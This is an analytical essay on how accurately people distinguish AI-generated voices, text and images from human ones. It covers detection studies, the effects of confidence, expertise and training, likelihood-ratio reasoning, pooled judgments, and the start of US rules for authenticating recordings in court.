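Phone calls remove the highest and lowest frequencies of a voice, which might also remove some traces of synthesis. Girard, D'Avirro and colleagues (2026) ran all the audio in *Human-Likeness and Conversational Preference Diverge for Synthesized Agent Speech in Customer-Service Calls* through a simulated telephone channel. Listeners heard a customer's question and then two versions of the same reply, one spoken by an actor and one by a commercial text-to-speech system. Asked which sounded more like a real person, they chose the machine in 19% of trials.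 The setup resembles a three-party test in which the judges cannot ask questions, and these listeners did far better than the interrogators who judged GPT-4.5 in text conversations.

Listeners can evidently still recognise a generic synthetic voice at phone quality when they have a real one for comparison. Girard and colleagues did not play the same clips at full quality, so it is unclear how much harder phone quality makes the task. They also used stock voices, which Lavan and colleagues' listeners identified fairly easily, and the software generated each line without any information about the conversation. A parent who answers the phone hears a single voice, possibly a clone, and can compare it only with memory.

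*Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026) used scam scripts about bank fraud, unpaid taxes and prizes, each delivered in a calm and an urgent style. The 22 participants classified 16 clips and were right 37.5% of the time. Most of them judged six of the eight AI clips to be human and five of the eight human clips to be AI. This is weak evidence, partly because accuracy that far below chance is hard to reconcile with the study's own sensitivity measure, which was near zero. Only two men recorded the human clips, and they read from scripts with "uhs" and pauses written in, which may have made them sound staged. The urgent clips also did not recreate a real emergency, because no participant believed that their own money or child was at risk.

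Distraction does not seem to make cloned voices much harder to recognise. Gohsen and colleagues asked 30 people to identify cloned newsreaders while they did a simple memory task, and the task did not generally reduce their accuracy. Showing news footage alongside the audio improved it. But these distractions were mild, and the participants knew they were looking for fakes.

In *I Hear, Therefore I Trust*, Erscoi and Kinnunen (2026) asked 47 listeners to mark the synthetic parts of 20 clips, and varied what they were led to expect. Some were warned that a malicious actor was targeting the platform, while others were told that they were evaluating a promising technology. The researchers also showed pleasant or unpleasant pictures before each clip, and labelled a random half of the clips as coming from a verified source. None of this reliably changed accuracy. Listeners marked only 8% of the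 fully synthetic speech, but 29% of the synthetic stretches in clips that also contained real speech, perhaps because the real voice gave them something to compare. The low figures partly reflect the method, because anything a listener left unmarked counted as judged real. A label on a screen is also a weak substitute for the context that scammers supply, such as a plausible story about a daughter's accident.

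AI voices have done worst in conversation, where the machine has to react as well as sound right. In *Human or Machine?*, volunteers recorded conversations of 20 to 60 seconds in a studio, and 397 people listened online and decided whether the second speaker was human. They called the nine AI systems human between 7% and 31% of the time, and real people human 87% of the time in English and 70% in Chinese. The researchers had already removed two obvious clues by evening out the pauses between speakers and discarding conversations in which a system revealed what it was.

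In separate ratings, the systems' logic and memory were close to human, but their rhythm was too regular, they rarely said "um" or breathed audibly, and they expressed little emotion. The researchers also generated dialogues with ordinary text-to-speech software, partly from scripts of real conversations, and these passed as human more often than most of the conversational systems did. A fraudster who writes the lines and uses software only for the voice may therefore be harder to catch than a fully automated caller. The test used systems from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

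### Listeners with no reason to suspect

Listeners outside the laboratory, like the teams in Yan and colleagues' chats, are not looking for a machine, and Barrington and colleagues expect them to be easier to fool. *You Creep! It Really Worked!* (2025) describes simulated scam calls with seven pairs of relatives or friends. One member of each pair lent their voice for cloning, and the other received a call in that voice from a number they trusted. The researchers interpreted the participants' accounts instead of measuring accuracy, and found the combination of cloned voice and trusted number highly persuasive. Participants thought it would work especially well in a family emergency. The only immediate defence they could think of was a codeword agreed in advance, which doesn't depend on recognising a voice.

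A cloned voice can also do harm without a phone call. *The Voiceprint Fallacy* describes an AI-generated recording that imitated the voice of a Maryland high-school principal making racist and antisemitic remarks. The school put him on leave, and police guarded his family's home after threats against them. People who heard the recording had no reason to ask whether a machine had made it, only whose voice it was, and the answer seemed obvious. Someone who knew the principal well could honestly have said that the recording sounded like him, which can be all that the federal rule on voice identification requires.

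## Do confidence, expertise or training make a judgment more reliable?

Confidence and professional expertise are poor guides to whether someone can tell if a machine made something, although one kind of experience does seem to help a great deal. A jury hearing from someone who had known that principal for years would probably trust a firm answer more than a hesitant one. It would probably also trust a sound engineer more than a shop assistant. These preferences are sensible for most other kinds of testimony.

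People with legal training were no better than anyone else at telling authentic material from AI-generated material in an experiment by Henry Zhuhao Wang, Gino Cerrone and Justin Sevier, summarized in Legal Theory Blog's *Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on the Authentication Illusion* (2026). The experiment asked 1,783 adults, including judges, lawyers and law students, to classify 28 images, videos, audio clips and passages of text. People did no better than guessing with the images and audio clips, and worse than guessing with the videos and written passages, so their overall score was slightly below chance. Participants were too ready to accept AI-generated images and audio as genuine and to dismiss real video and text as fabricated. A juror with these habits might believe a forged audio confession and ignore footage of a real assault.

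Some participants may have noticed real differences and misread them, as interrogators did with GPT-4.5. But with only 28 items, a few odd-looking real videos could have lowered the average. Most studies find that people do somewhat better than chance. Müller and Choong cite a review of 56 studies with 86,155 participants, in which overall accuracy was 55.5%. The result for legal training is more reliable than the exact score, because an unlucky choice of items would have affected lawyers and everyone else alike.

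### Confidence

Confidence was a poor guide to accuracy in the same experiment. Participants were most confident about the medium they judged least accurately. Completing the task made them less confident, but the size of the drop had little to do with how well they had done.

People also overrate their accuracy even after repeated feedback. Hashmi, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling the Mind Twice*, had 110 people judge videos, some with altered faces or voices, and showed them the right answer after every judgment. At the end, participants' confidence was still about 12 points higher than their accuracy. Bhatti and colleagues found that listeners were often moderately or highly confident about the scam calls they misjudged. Jones and Bergen print four sample games in which the interrogator mistook the AI for the human, with stated confidence between 80% and 87%. One was 87% sure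 that ELIZA was the human, apparently because the real person in the other chat had been hostile.

Jones and Bergen's exit survey gives a fairer picture than those four games, which are illustrations. Students who thought they had done well generally had done better than the others, but online workers' estimates of their own accuracy were not reliably related to their results.

Two studies of images found a clearer link between confidence and accuracy. Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026), in *Can You Trust What You See?*, showed 136 people real photographs and AI-generated images of the kind seen in consumer and insurance disputes, such as dented cars, spoiled food and receipts. Accuracy was 64.8% overall and rose with stated confidence from about 30% to 82%. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.38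 between 1,667 people's confidence in their ability to spot AI portraits and their actual accuracy, so confidence explains only about a seventh of the variation in accuracy between people. *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026) reports that other research is also divided, with some studies finding a modest positive link and others finding people confidently wrong.

Part of the disagreement probably comes from the quality of the fakes. If an image contains an obvious flaw, a viewer who spots it will be sure and right. Tan and colleagues used six image generators, and accuracy on the two strongest was 48.5% and 51.0%. When viewers can barely tell real images from fake ones, their confidence is unlikely to help much. Someone forging evidence also has good reason to use a strong generator.

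A court also has less to work with than these researchers, who could compare many answers on one scale, while a court hears one person say "absolutely" once. *Sure Enough to Share?* (2026) distinguishes between overestimating one's score, overestimating one's standing relative to other people, and being too certain about a particular answer, and notes that these need not occur together. So a witness who freely admits to being bad at spotting fakes may still be far too sure about the recording in question.

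### Experience with AI

Jones and Bergen found no sign that familiarity with chatbots helps people recognise one. They tested nine characteristics, including age, knowledge of language models and how often participants talked to chatbots, and none predicted accuracy among both the students and the online workers. Among the workers, accuracy varied with gender, the number of games played and how intelligent people thought AI was. None of these effects appeared among the students, and with this many tests, a few can look important by chance.

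Müller and Choong's listening game produced a similar result for voices. Neither age nor being a native English speaker made much difference. Players who gave themselves the top rating for computing skill scored about four points higher than everyone else, and scores were indistinguishable across the other four ratings.

In one study, however, people who regularly used AI for writing were much better than others at recognizing AI text. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, paid nine freelancers to judge whether a human or an AI had written non-fiction articles of under 1,000 words. Half of the articles came from American newspapers and magazines, and an AI wrote the other half using the same titles and subtitles. Four of the readers did not use language models, or used them only for things other than writing. On the first 60 articles,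 they labeled 57% of the AI articles and 52% of the human ones as AI, hardly better than guessing. The other five, who regularly used AI for writing or editing, identified 93% of the AI articles and wrongly flagged fewer than 5% of the human ones.

Nobody had trained these five readers or told them which of their answers were right, yet their majority vote was wrong on only one of 300 articles. Confidence would have been a poor way to find them, because inexperienced readers rated their confidence almost as high (4.03 out of 5) as experienced readers did (4.39).

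Inexperienced readers took any fancy word or neutral tone as a sign of AI, and believed that people write more grammatically than machines. Experienced readers knew which words the models overuse, such as "testament" and "crucial", and knew that human writers make more grammatical errors. They also noticed when sentences always listed three items and when every quoted expert spoke in the same voice.

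Russell and colleagues' result is compatible with Jones and Bergen's because the two studies measured different kinds of experience. Jones and Bergen asked how often people talked to chatbots. Someone can do that every day for recipes and directions without studying the prose, whereas a person who edits AI drafts for a living has to notice what is wrong with them. The studies also used different material, and a long article in a model's normal style shows more of its habits than short, slangy chat messages do.

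Selection also matters. Russell and colleagues noticed that one of their first five readers was nearly perfect, then recruited four more people with a similar background. Their study shows that skilled readers exist and that a certain background helps to find them, but five people selected this way can't show how skilled the average frequent user is. Ordinary readers do resemble the inexperienced group. In *Can Humans Tell?*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) asked 1,054 people about news articles, some written by one of six language models, and found that participants could not reliably identify the source.

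Skill at telling human from machine appears to be narrow. *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general* (Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues, 2026) tested the same people on faces and voices. They did better than chance on both, but being good at faces did not make someone good at voices. Expertise in AI-written text is therefore no special reason to believe a witness about a phone call. Lavan and colleagues suggest that musicians, phoneticians and audio engineers might hear more than the listeners in their study did, but they did not test these groups.

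Even the most experienced specialists may now struggle without their tools. PYMNTS's *Deepfakes Leave Digital Forensics Expert Doubting His Abilities* (2026) reports that Hany Farid, a digital forensics researcher at Berkeley and a co-author of Barrington and colleagues' study of cloned voices, has begun to fail his own tests. "I feel like I'm going blind," he told the New York Times. He remains confident in his abilities when he has time to investigate. His expertise lies in his methods, and his unaided judgments of images and voices are no longer much better evidence than other people's.

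### Hints and practice

Most people do not edit AI text for a living, but in one experiment a short lesson clearly helped people spot it. Hosseinpourkhoshkbari, Muttreja and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Spot the Virtual Patient (VP)?*, showed 50 psychology students 20 exchanges between a doctor and a patient. Junior doctors had played the patient in ten of them, and GPT-4o had done so in the other ten. Half of the students also received a written hint that a computer's answers tend to be more formal, to avoid "um", "ah" and repeated words, and sometimes to be a bit longer.

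Without the hint, students recognised 32% of the AI patients and 78% of the human ones. With it, they recognised 52% and 85%, so they did not become more likely to mistake people for machines. Overall accuracy rose from 55% to 68%, but the students' confidence did not rise significantly, which is another reason to be careful about inferring accuracy from confidence.

The hint worked because it described the material the students were judging. The researchers had based it on more than 1,000 annotated turns of conversation, and the AI patients all came from a single model that had not been told to stammer. One of its tips was still doubtful, because in the 44 conversations they analyzed, the human patients used more words in total than the AI ones, about 30,400 against 27,500.

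Training with voices has been less successful. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had 30 Mandarin speakers judge 297 sentences, listen for about 12 minutes to recordings labeled "human" or "AI", then judge 297 new sentences. Their ability to tell human speech from AI speech rose from 0.38 to 0.54 on a scale where zero means guessing, a gain that could be due to chance. They did become much more willing to answer "AI". Two-thirds of the recordings were AI-generated, and Yang and colleagues suggest that listeners may simply have learned that AI voices were common in the experiment.

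They also recorded the listeners' brain activity, which differed between human and AI speech after the training but not measurably before it. The listeners may therefore have been picking up differences that they could not yet use. Yang and colleagues hope that better training could make these differences usable, but their experiment did not show this.

Longer practice with feedback brings modest gains. Müller and Choong's players saw the correct answer after every clip. Their accuracy was 67% in the first five rounds and 71% among people who had played more than 15 rounds, and it stopped improving after about 20. Some of that gain may come from weaker players dropping out, since only 136 of the 1,768 players reached round 50.

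Hashmi and colleagues gave their participants an even easier task by showing them the same videos again after they had seen the correct answers. Someone with a good memory could have scored close to 100%, but accuracy rose from 63% to 68% on one set of 40 videos and from 60% to 68% on another. People missed fewer fakes and were as likely as before to call a real video fake. They changed their answers on about 30% of the videos, sometimes from right to wrong. Because the videos were repeated, the gain is weak evidence of how participants would have done with new ones.

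Whether training helps people judge faces depends on its content. *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* (2025) found that neither ten practice images with feedback nor an explanation of how image generators work improved people's judgments. It cites other research in which watching a real face change step by step into an AI-generated one did help. In *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5* (2026), 524 people received training through a video and practice tasks that pointed out specific visual flaws, and 342 of them were retested five months later. The paper concludes that the benefit can last. It also reports that 90% of participants believed the training had improved their ability, but this is weak evidence because people estimate their own skill badly.

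### Cues that stop working

Successful training teaches people how one generation of models differs from humans, but the next generation may not differ in the same way. Russell and colleagues' tests of experienced readers show how a change of model can undo one person's accuracy. After the articles by GPT-4o, the readers judged articles by Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then GPT-4o articles paraphrased by software, then articles by o1-pro, a newer OpenAI model. For the last set, the researchers bought lists of clues from the readers, combined them into a guidebook, and told o1-pro to avoid everything in it. Each set contained 30 AI articles and 30 human ones. The table gives each reader's hit rate, with the false alarm rate in brackets.

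| Reader | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o, paraphrased | o1-pro | o1-pro with the guidebook |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% (3%) | 100% (0%) | 100% (0%) | 97% (7%) | 90% (23%) |
| 2 | 97% (0%) | 80% (30%) | 87% (10%) | 90% (10%) | 87% (10%) |
| 3 | 87% (7%) | 100% (0%) | 93% (0%) | 17% (0%) | 0% (3%) |
| 4 | 90% (7%) | 97% (13%) | 100% (10%) | 100% (0%) | 100% (0%) |
| 5 | 93% (0%) | 93% (7%) | 93% (0%) | 93% (0%) | 93% (0%) |

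Reader 3 never mentioned formality when explaining verdicts on the Claude and paraphrased sets. O1-pro often used contractions and slang, which the reader took as signs of human writing, so reader 3 went from catching 28 of 30 AI articles to catching five, and then none. Reader 2 relied heavily on words that AI overuses but had never used Claude, which overuses different ones, and wrongly flagged nine of the 30 human articles in the Claude set.

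A court that had tested reader 3 on the first three sets would have had good grounds to trust the next answer, but that answer would have been nearly worthless as evidence that a person wrote the article. The other four readers remained accurate, even against a model that had been given their own clues. They used a wider range of signs, including originality, the flow of an article and the sound of its quotations, which are harder to remove with a prompt. The majority vote was still correct on all 60 articles in the last set, but a court may hear only from the one reader a new model misleads.

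Cues have misled people in other studies too. Readers in Zhao and colleagues' experiment kept treating length as a sign of AI after GPT-5 had stopped writing longer answers than people. Bhatti and colleagues' listeners relied on pauses, filler words and emotional expression, but the scripts for the AI voices already contained "uhs" and "ums". The hint that helped the students with virtual patients would also fail against a model whose prompt asked for hesitations and repeated words. When Russell and colleagues' experienced readers mistook human writing for AI, they often pointed to words like "delve" and "crucial", which people use too.

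### Suspicion without skill

General warnings about AI seem mostly to make people more suspicious without giving them a specific cue to look for. *Intellectual Humility as a Cognitive Filter for AI-Generated Health Misinformation* (2026) describes an experiment by Köbis and Mossink that warned readers a text might be AI-written. The warning did not significantly improve accuracy, but it lowered readers' trust in the text. In Yang and colleagues' study, training barely improved listeners' ability to hear the difference, but they answered "AI" much more often afterward.

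For example, suppose a warning makes a listener more willing to say "AI" but no better at telling cloned voices from genuine ones. Before the warning, the listener has the rates that Barrington and colleagues measured for cloned voices, a hit rate of 61% and a false alarm rate of 33%. In the standard model of such judgments, if the warning raises the hit rate to 75%, the false alarm rate rises to about 48%. When half of the voices are clones, accuracy is about 64% both before and after the warning. If only five recordings in 100 are fake, the warned listener catches less than one extra fake on average and wrongly rejects about 15 more genuine recordings.

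Real training and mere suspicion can both make people catch more fakes, but suspicion also raises the false alarm rate. That rate did not rise among the students with the hint or among Hashmi and colleagues' participants, so they had learned or remembered something. A course that reports only how many deepfakes its graduates catch omits the false alarm rate, which is the figure a court most needs.

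Müller and Choong argue that public campaigns about deepfakes should warn against excessive doubt as well as teach detection. The same applies at trial, where a judge who tells jurors only that recordings can be faked may lead them to reject more genuine ones without making them better at recognising fakes.

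## How much should one person's judgment change the odds?

A warning about deepfakes makes people say "AI" more often, but it also weakens that answer as evidence. Before the warning, the listener in the example above said "AI" about 61% of clones and 33% of genuine voices, so the answer was about 1.9 times as probable when the voice was a clone. After the warning, the rates were 75% and 48%, so the answer was only about 1.6 times as probable. The values 1.9 and 1.6 are likelihood ratios. A likelihood ratio is the probability that someone would make a statement if one account of events is true, divided by the probability that they would make it if a rival account is true. A ratio of 1 means the statement is not evidence for either account, and a ratio below 1 means it favors the rival account. When the statement is "it was an AI", the ratio is the hit rate divided by the false alarm rate.

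The ratio shows how far a statement should move an opinion. Where the opinion ends up also depends on where it started, that is, on the odds before anyone testified. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021) gives the rule, which is a form of Bayes' theorem:

new odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The odds are the probability of one account divided by the probability of the other. The invented listener in the first section heard 40 AI callers and 160 people, so the prior odds of an AI were 40 to 160, or 0.25. A hit rate of 70% and a false alarm rate of 20% give a ratio of 3.5, and multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives odds of 0.875 after the listener says "AI". Counting the calls gives the same result, because the listener said "AI" about 28 machines and 32 people, and 28 divided by 32 is 0.875.

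People often forget the prior odds. In the encyclopedia's example, a defendant's blood matches a stain, and 5% of unrelated people would match it too. If the defendant was 1% likely to be the source before the test, the match raises that to only about 17%, but someone who forgets the prior odds may conclude that it is 95%. A juror makes the same mistake by concluding that a voice is 61% likely to be a clone because a witness called it one and listeners catch 61% of clones.

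### "It sounded like AI"

Barrington and colleagues' listeners judged 60.8% of the clones and 32.6% of the real clips to be AI, which gives the ratio of 1.9. If one call in ten comes from an AI, the prior odds are 1 to 9. Testimony that the caller sounded like AI raises them to about 1.9 to 9, a probability of 17%. Testimony that the caller sounded human lowers the probability from 10% to about 6%. If half of all calls came from AIs, testimony that the caller sounded like AI would raise the probability from 50% to 65%, so the assumed base rate matters more than the testimony.

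Even very strong evidence can fail to overcome low prior odds. *Quantifying the strength of firearms comparisons based on error rate studies* gives an example in which 100,000 guns are equally likely to have fired a shot, and a comparison with a likelihood ratio of 10,000 then points to one of them. The odds that this gun fired the shot are still only about 1 to 10. *Providing a Forensic Expert Opinion on the "Degree of Force"* advises forensic experts to give the likelihood ratio but not the prior odds, which depend on information outside their expertise. A researcher testifying about listening experiments could likewise give the ratio of 1.9 but not the prior of one call in ten.

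The figure of 1.9 also assumes that witnesses report what they heard. *Measuring evidential phenomena for complex reasoning patterns about a mass of evidence* repeats the evidence scholar David Schum's point that a report of an event is not the event. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a witness would have said "AI" whatever the caller sounded like, perhaps because the witness is suing over automated calls. The probability that the witness says "AI" is then about 69% for a clone and 46% for a real person, and the ratio falls from 1.9 to 1.5.

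### "That was his voice"

Based on the median rates in Barrington and colleagues' identity study, a listener saying "that was his voice" multiplies the odds that it was the real speaker rather than a similar-sounding stranger by about 9 (100% divided by 11.1%). For the real speaker rather than a clone of his voice, the odds rise by a factor of only about 1.2 (100% divided by 83.3%).

Suppose a court thinks it 50% likely that the man left a voicemail, 25% likely that an impostor with a similar voice did, and 25% likely that someone used a clone. After a witness says "that was his voice", the probabilities become 68% for the man, 4% for the impostor and 28% for the clone. The testimony nearly rules out the impostor but makes the clone slightly more likely.

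These figures are based on medians, but a likelihood ratio should be based on the share of all answers. The 100% overstates that share, because about four in ten listeners rejected at least one genuine pair. Tang and Groh's averages, from recordings made on different occasions, give a ratio of only about 2.7 against a stranger (69% divided by 26%). The ratio against a clone is still 1.2 (69% divided by 59%).

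Almost all of these listeners were also judging strangers' voices. A mother's judgment that a voice is her daughter's would probably be better evidence for ruling out an impostor, but not necessarily for ruling out a clone.

### Choosing the human in a three-party test

In a three-party test, the interrogator judges which of two partners is the human and which is the AI. Each partner is equally likely to be the human at the start, so the prior odds are 1. When the AI was ELIZA, Jones and Bergen's interrogators picked the real person in 77% of games. An interrogator was therefore 0.77 / 0.23, or about 3.3, times as likely to choose a given partner if that partner was the human as if it was the AI. When the AI was GPT-4.5 with the persona prompt, the ratio was 0.27 / 0.73, or about 0.4, so the partner the interrogator chose was more likely to be the machine.

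GPT-4.5 without the persona prompt gives a ratio of 0.64 / 0.36, about 1.8. Knowing which model took part is therefore not enough to tell which way a judgment shifts the odds, because a few lines of instructions can reverse the direction. In the 15-minute games the ratio was about 4.9 against ELIZA and 0.7 against GPT-5. More time may have made the interrogators' choices better evidence against ELIZA, but against GPT-5 their choices were still wrong more often than right.

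### When nobody knows which system was used

How much a lay judgment should change the odds depends on the system that produced the voice or text. The table applies the published rates for voices to the statement "it sounded like AI", starting from a 10% probability that the voice was AI. Müller and Choong's figures include one group of fakes from ASVspoof 5, a public collection for testing detection software. Players caught 86% of those fakes.

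| Voices that listeners judged | Likelihood ratio | 10% becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Lavan and colleagues, generic voices, first experiment | 3.1 | 26% |
| Listening game, 2021, older systems | 2.7 | 23% |
| Müller and Choong, ASVspoof 5 | 2.4 | 21% |
| Lavan and colleagues, generic voices, third experiment | 2.2 | 19% |
| Müller and Choong, all 138 systems | 2.0 | 18% |
| Barrington and colleagues, clones | 1.9 | 17% |
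| Müller and Choong, commercial services | 1.7 | 16% |
| Lavan and colleagues, clones, third experiment | 1.1 | 11% |

In Lavan and colleagues' third experiment, which mixed generic voices and clones, the answer "AI" had twice the weight for a generic voice as for a clone, where it was almost worthless as evidence. The ratio fell from 2.7 in 2021 to 2.0 in 2026 for a different reason, mainly that players trusted real speech less. They caught nearly as many fakes as before, and if their trust in real speech had not changed, the ratio would still be about 2.6. Even the 2.0 depends on the game's design, because Müller and Choong's software played the more deceptive systems more often.

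If nobody knows which system was used, the right hit rate is an average over the systems it might have been, weighted by how likely each one is. In a three-party test where the machine was equally likely to be ELIZA or GPT-4.5 with the persona prompt, interrogators would pick the real person 52% of the time, and the ratio would be 1.08. Their choice would be almost no evidence of who is human, although it would be informative if one knew which of the two machines was used.

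A court therefore cannot simply reverse a kind of judgment that tends to be wrong. Reversing it makes sense in a laboratory, where the researcher knows that the machine was GPT-4.5 with the persona prompt. A court would first have to find that the machine, if there was one, was probably that well disguised. In the mixture of ELIZA and GPT-4.5, reversing the choice helps only if GPT-4.5 was more than 54% likely to be the machine. The parties will often disagree about how well disguised any machine was, and evidence that settled this might also settle whether a machine was speaking, which would make the witness unnecessary.

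A company may admit that it uses a particular voice agent for some calls and human staff for the rest, but deny that the agent made the call in question. Someone could then play both kinds of call to a sample of listeners and measure the likelihood ratio directly.

### Do more listeners help?

Several weak judgments might together be strong evidence. French mathematicians, starting with Condorcet in 1785, made calculations of this kind about juries. If eleven listeners with the rates that Barrington and colleagues measured judge a voice separately, and their errors are independent, a majority will say "AI" for about 77% of clones, compared with 61% for one listener, and for about 11% of real voices, compared with 33%. A majority verdict of "AI" then has a likelihood ratio of about 7, which raises a probability of 10% to about 43%. If all eleven say "AI", the ratio is one listener's ratio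 of about 1.9 raised to the eleventh power, or about 950.

That calculation fails if listeners tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose half of all clones are poor and 90% of listeners catch them, while the other half are good and only 32% of listeners catch them. One listener still catches 61% of clones on average. But a majority of eleven listeners catches nearly all the poor clones and about 10% of the good ones, which is only 55% overall.

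In this example, shared errors weaken a "human" verdict the most. If listeners' errors were independent, a majority of eleven saying "human" would cut the odds of a clone to about a quarter of their earlier value. With the two kinds of clone, the same majority cuts the odds only to about half, hardly better than one listener's answer does. If a skilled forger made the recording, so that any clone would be a good one, neither verdict from the majority changes the odds.

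The trial of Sally Clark shows the harm a false assumption of independence can do. Her first baby son died in 1996 and her second in 1998. A pediatrician testified that the chance of sudden infant death in a family like hers was 1 in 8,543, and multiplied that figure by itself to get 1 in 73 million for two such deaths. This assumed the deaths were independent, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a genetic or environmental cause could have made both more likely. The jury convicted her of murder, and an appeal court later reversed the verdict. A similar problem arises when two relatives both recognize a voice on the same voicemail. If a clone was good enough to fool one of them, it probably fooled the other too.

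In *Beyond Seeing Is Believing*, Soprano, Cioci and Mizzaro (2026) measured the effect of pooling people's judgments of 96 videos. A quarter were authentic, and the rest had altered sound, pictures or both. Ten online workers judged each video, and a tie counted as a verdict of authentic. Individual workers wrongly flagged 22.5% of the authentic videos as fake, while the majority flagged 8.3%. But the majority also missed more fakes. In a set of clips about seven seconds long, individuals missed 55% of the fakes and the majority missed 72%. In a set of clips about a minute long, the figures were 37% and 44%.

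Majority voting seems to have failed on the two sets for different reasons. Individuals caught fewer than half of the fakes in the short clips, so a majority vote amplified their errors. Ten independent people with that hit rate would have caught 27% of the fakes by majority vote, and the actual majority caught 28%. With the longer clips, a majority of independent workers would have caught about 71%, but the actual majority caught only 56%, which suggests that the workers missed the same videos. They missed 58% of the videos with both sound and pictures altered, compared with 28% when only the sound was altered and 23% when only the pictures were.

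Soprano and colleagues also tried giving more weight to workers who had been right about other videos. The group then caught more of the fakes, 36% of the short ones and 67% of the longer ones, but it also flagged two or three times as many authentic videos. Each set had only 12 authentic videos, so one changed verdict moves the false alarm rate by about eight points, and all of these figures are rough.

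Pooling people's judgments of voices has both succeeded and failed. Mai, Bray and colleagues (2023), in *Warning*, asked listeners to judge clips of real and synthetic speech and averaged their answers, weighted by confidence. They measured how often a fake was rated more suspicious than a real clip, which would be 50% by guessing. Individual listeners scored about 74% and the averaged crowd about 95%, as good as software trained on the same voices. But the fakes came from one older synthesizer imitating one woman in each language, and presumably had flaws that most people could faintly hear. The score also measures how well a crowd ranks many clips, while a court has one recording and nothing to rank it against.

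Erscoi and Kinnunen used newer voices. The majority vote of their listeners was right about four of the five authentic clips and none of the five fully synthetic ones. Adding more listeners would not have helped, because most listeners were wrong about each fake. The same thing would happen in a three-party test with GPT-4.5 and its persona prompt. If each of eleven interrogators has a 27% chance of picking the real person, their majority has only a 5% chance of doing so.

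Jurors talk before they decide, which can help if one of them points out a flaw that the others can check. But it also makes their errors less independent, and a confident juror may persuade the others without being more accurate. The Academy of Social Sciences' *Assessing the Impact of Deepfakes on Trust in Evidence* describes a mock trial from September 2023 in which laypeople weighed a real video filmed by a member of the public. The exercise can show how people reason about authenticity, but because its one video was genuine, it can't measure how often a jury would catch a fake.

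### Objections to putting a number on testimony

Jurors do not multiply odds, and some legal scholars think this shows that probability is the wrong model of proof. Ronald Allen and Michael Pardo argue for a theory they call relative plausibility, in which jurors compare the two sides' explanations and ask which fits the evidence better, considering how coherent, simple and complete each one is. Lazic (2026), in *Relative Plausibility Versus Probabilism*, replies that the two theories answer different questions. Allen and Pardo describe the task that jurors perform, and probability theory describes a way of performing it consistently, much as sorting numbers is a task and a sorting algorithm is one way to do it. Lazic relies on a theorem by the physicist Richard Cox that judgments of plausibility must follow the rules of probability if they meet a few conditions, for example that the order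 of the evidence makes no difference. Jurors who meet those conditions are then computing the new odds when they compare the plausibility of two explanations.

Lazic shows that the theories are compatible, but not that jurors meet Cox's conditions, and a juror who ignores base rates does not meet them. Lazic also suggests that starting from even odds will often be appropriate, although base rates can be added as evidence. For a disputed phone call, the resulting probability is 65% with even starting odds and 17% once base rates are added.

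Comparing explanations improves how a court would handle testimony such as "that was his voice". Lazic asks the defense to offer a specific rival explanation, not merely deny the charge. The weight of the testimony depends on which rival explanation the defense offers. It favors the voice being his by about 9 to 1 over an impostor, but only by about 1.2 to 1 over a voice clone.

A second objection is that any number gives a false impression of precision. The published ratios for voices run from 1.1 to 3.1, and nobody can say which applies to a particular call. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people can use ranges where exact probabilities are unavailable, and this range is enough to reach a useful conclusion. To make a 10% probability more likely than not, a statement needs a ratio above 9. All the published ratios are far below that, so the statement would need substantial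 support from other evidence.

The rates also describe groups, while a court hears one person, and the choice of group can matter a great deal. In Russell and colleagues' experiment with AI-written articles, the ratio for a judgment of "AI-generated" was about 1.1 when the reader rarely used AI for writing and above 18 when the reader used it regularly. A witness belongs to many groups, and the evidence does not show which one to use, a difficulty philosophers call the reference class problem. Testing the witness on similar material would help, but even a personal record can mislead, since reader 3 did far worse when the model changed.

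Experts disagree about whether one person can give another a likelihood ratio to use. The statisticians Steven Lund and Hari Iyer argue that the theory behind it applies only to someone making up their own mind, not to an expert informing a court. Aitken, Nordgaard and colleagues (2018) dispute this in *Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Forensic Evidence*. Lay judgments partly avoid the problem, because the hit rates come from published experiments that both sides can examine. But deciding to apply those rates to this witness and this call is still a personal judgment, and jurors would need to hear the reasons for it.

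The most troubling objection concerns the prior odds. If an AI makes nine in ten of a company's calls, the probability that it made any particular call is 90% before the plaintiff testifies, yet many people would hesitate to find against the company on that figure alone. Philosophers have debated such cases since the 1970s. One possible response is that a court needs evidence about the particular call, which a witness provides even if the testimony barely changes the odds.

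A likelihood ratio measures only the probative value of evidence, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Legal Concept of Evidence* distinguishes from whether the evidence is sufficient and how complete it is. Testimony that a caller sounded like a machine might have a ratio of 1.9 in each of two cases. If the witness in one case recorded the call but has not produced the recording, a court has good reason to treat that case differently.

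## How do courts decide whether a recorded voice or video is genuine?

An American court deals with a recording in two stages. The judge decides whether the jury may hear or see it, and the jury then decides whether to believe it. In the first stage, called authentication, the party offering the recording (the proponent) must show that it is what they say it is, and the party resisting it (the opponent) can object. The standard for authentication is low. Lay judgments can decide both stages.

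### From the objection to the verdict

Suppose an employee sues for harassment and offers a threatening voicemail that she says her manager left. Under Rule 901(a) of the Federal Rules of Evidence, she must produce "evidence sufficient to support a finding" that he left it. The judge asks only whether a reasonable jury could find that he did, even if the judge is not convinced, and leaves most doubts about her evidence to the jury.

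Under Rule 901(b)(1), for example, a witness with knowledge can authenticate an item by testifying that it is what the proponent claims. For a film, the witness is often someone who saw the event. A defense lawyer's *Appellant Reply Brief* (2025) in an Iowa appeal cites State v. Deering (1980) for the principle that a person who watched an event can authenticate a film of it by testifying that the film portrays it accurately. Such a witness compares the film with their memory of the event and does not need to spot signs of editing.

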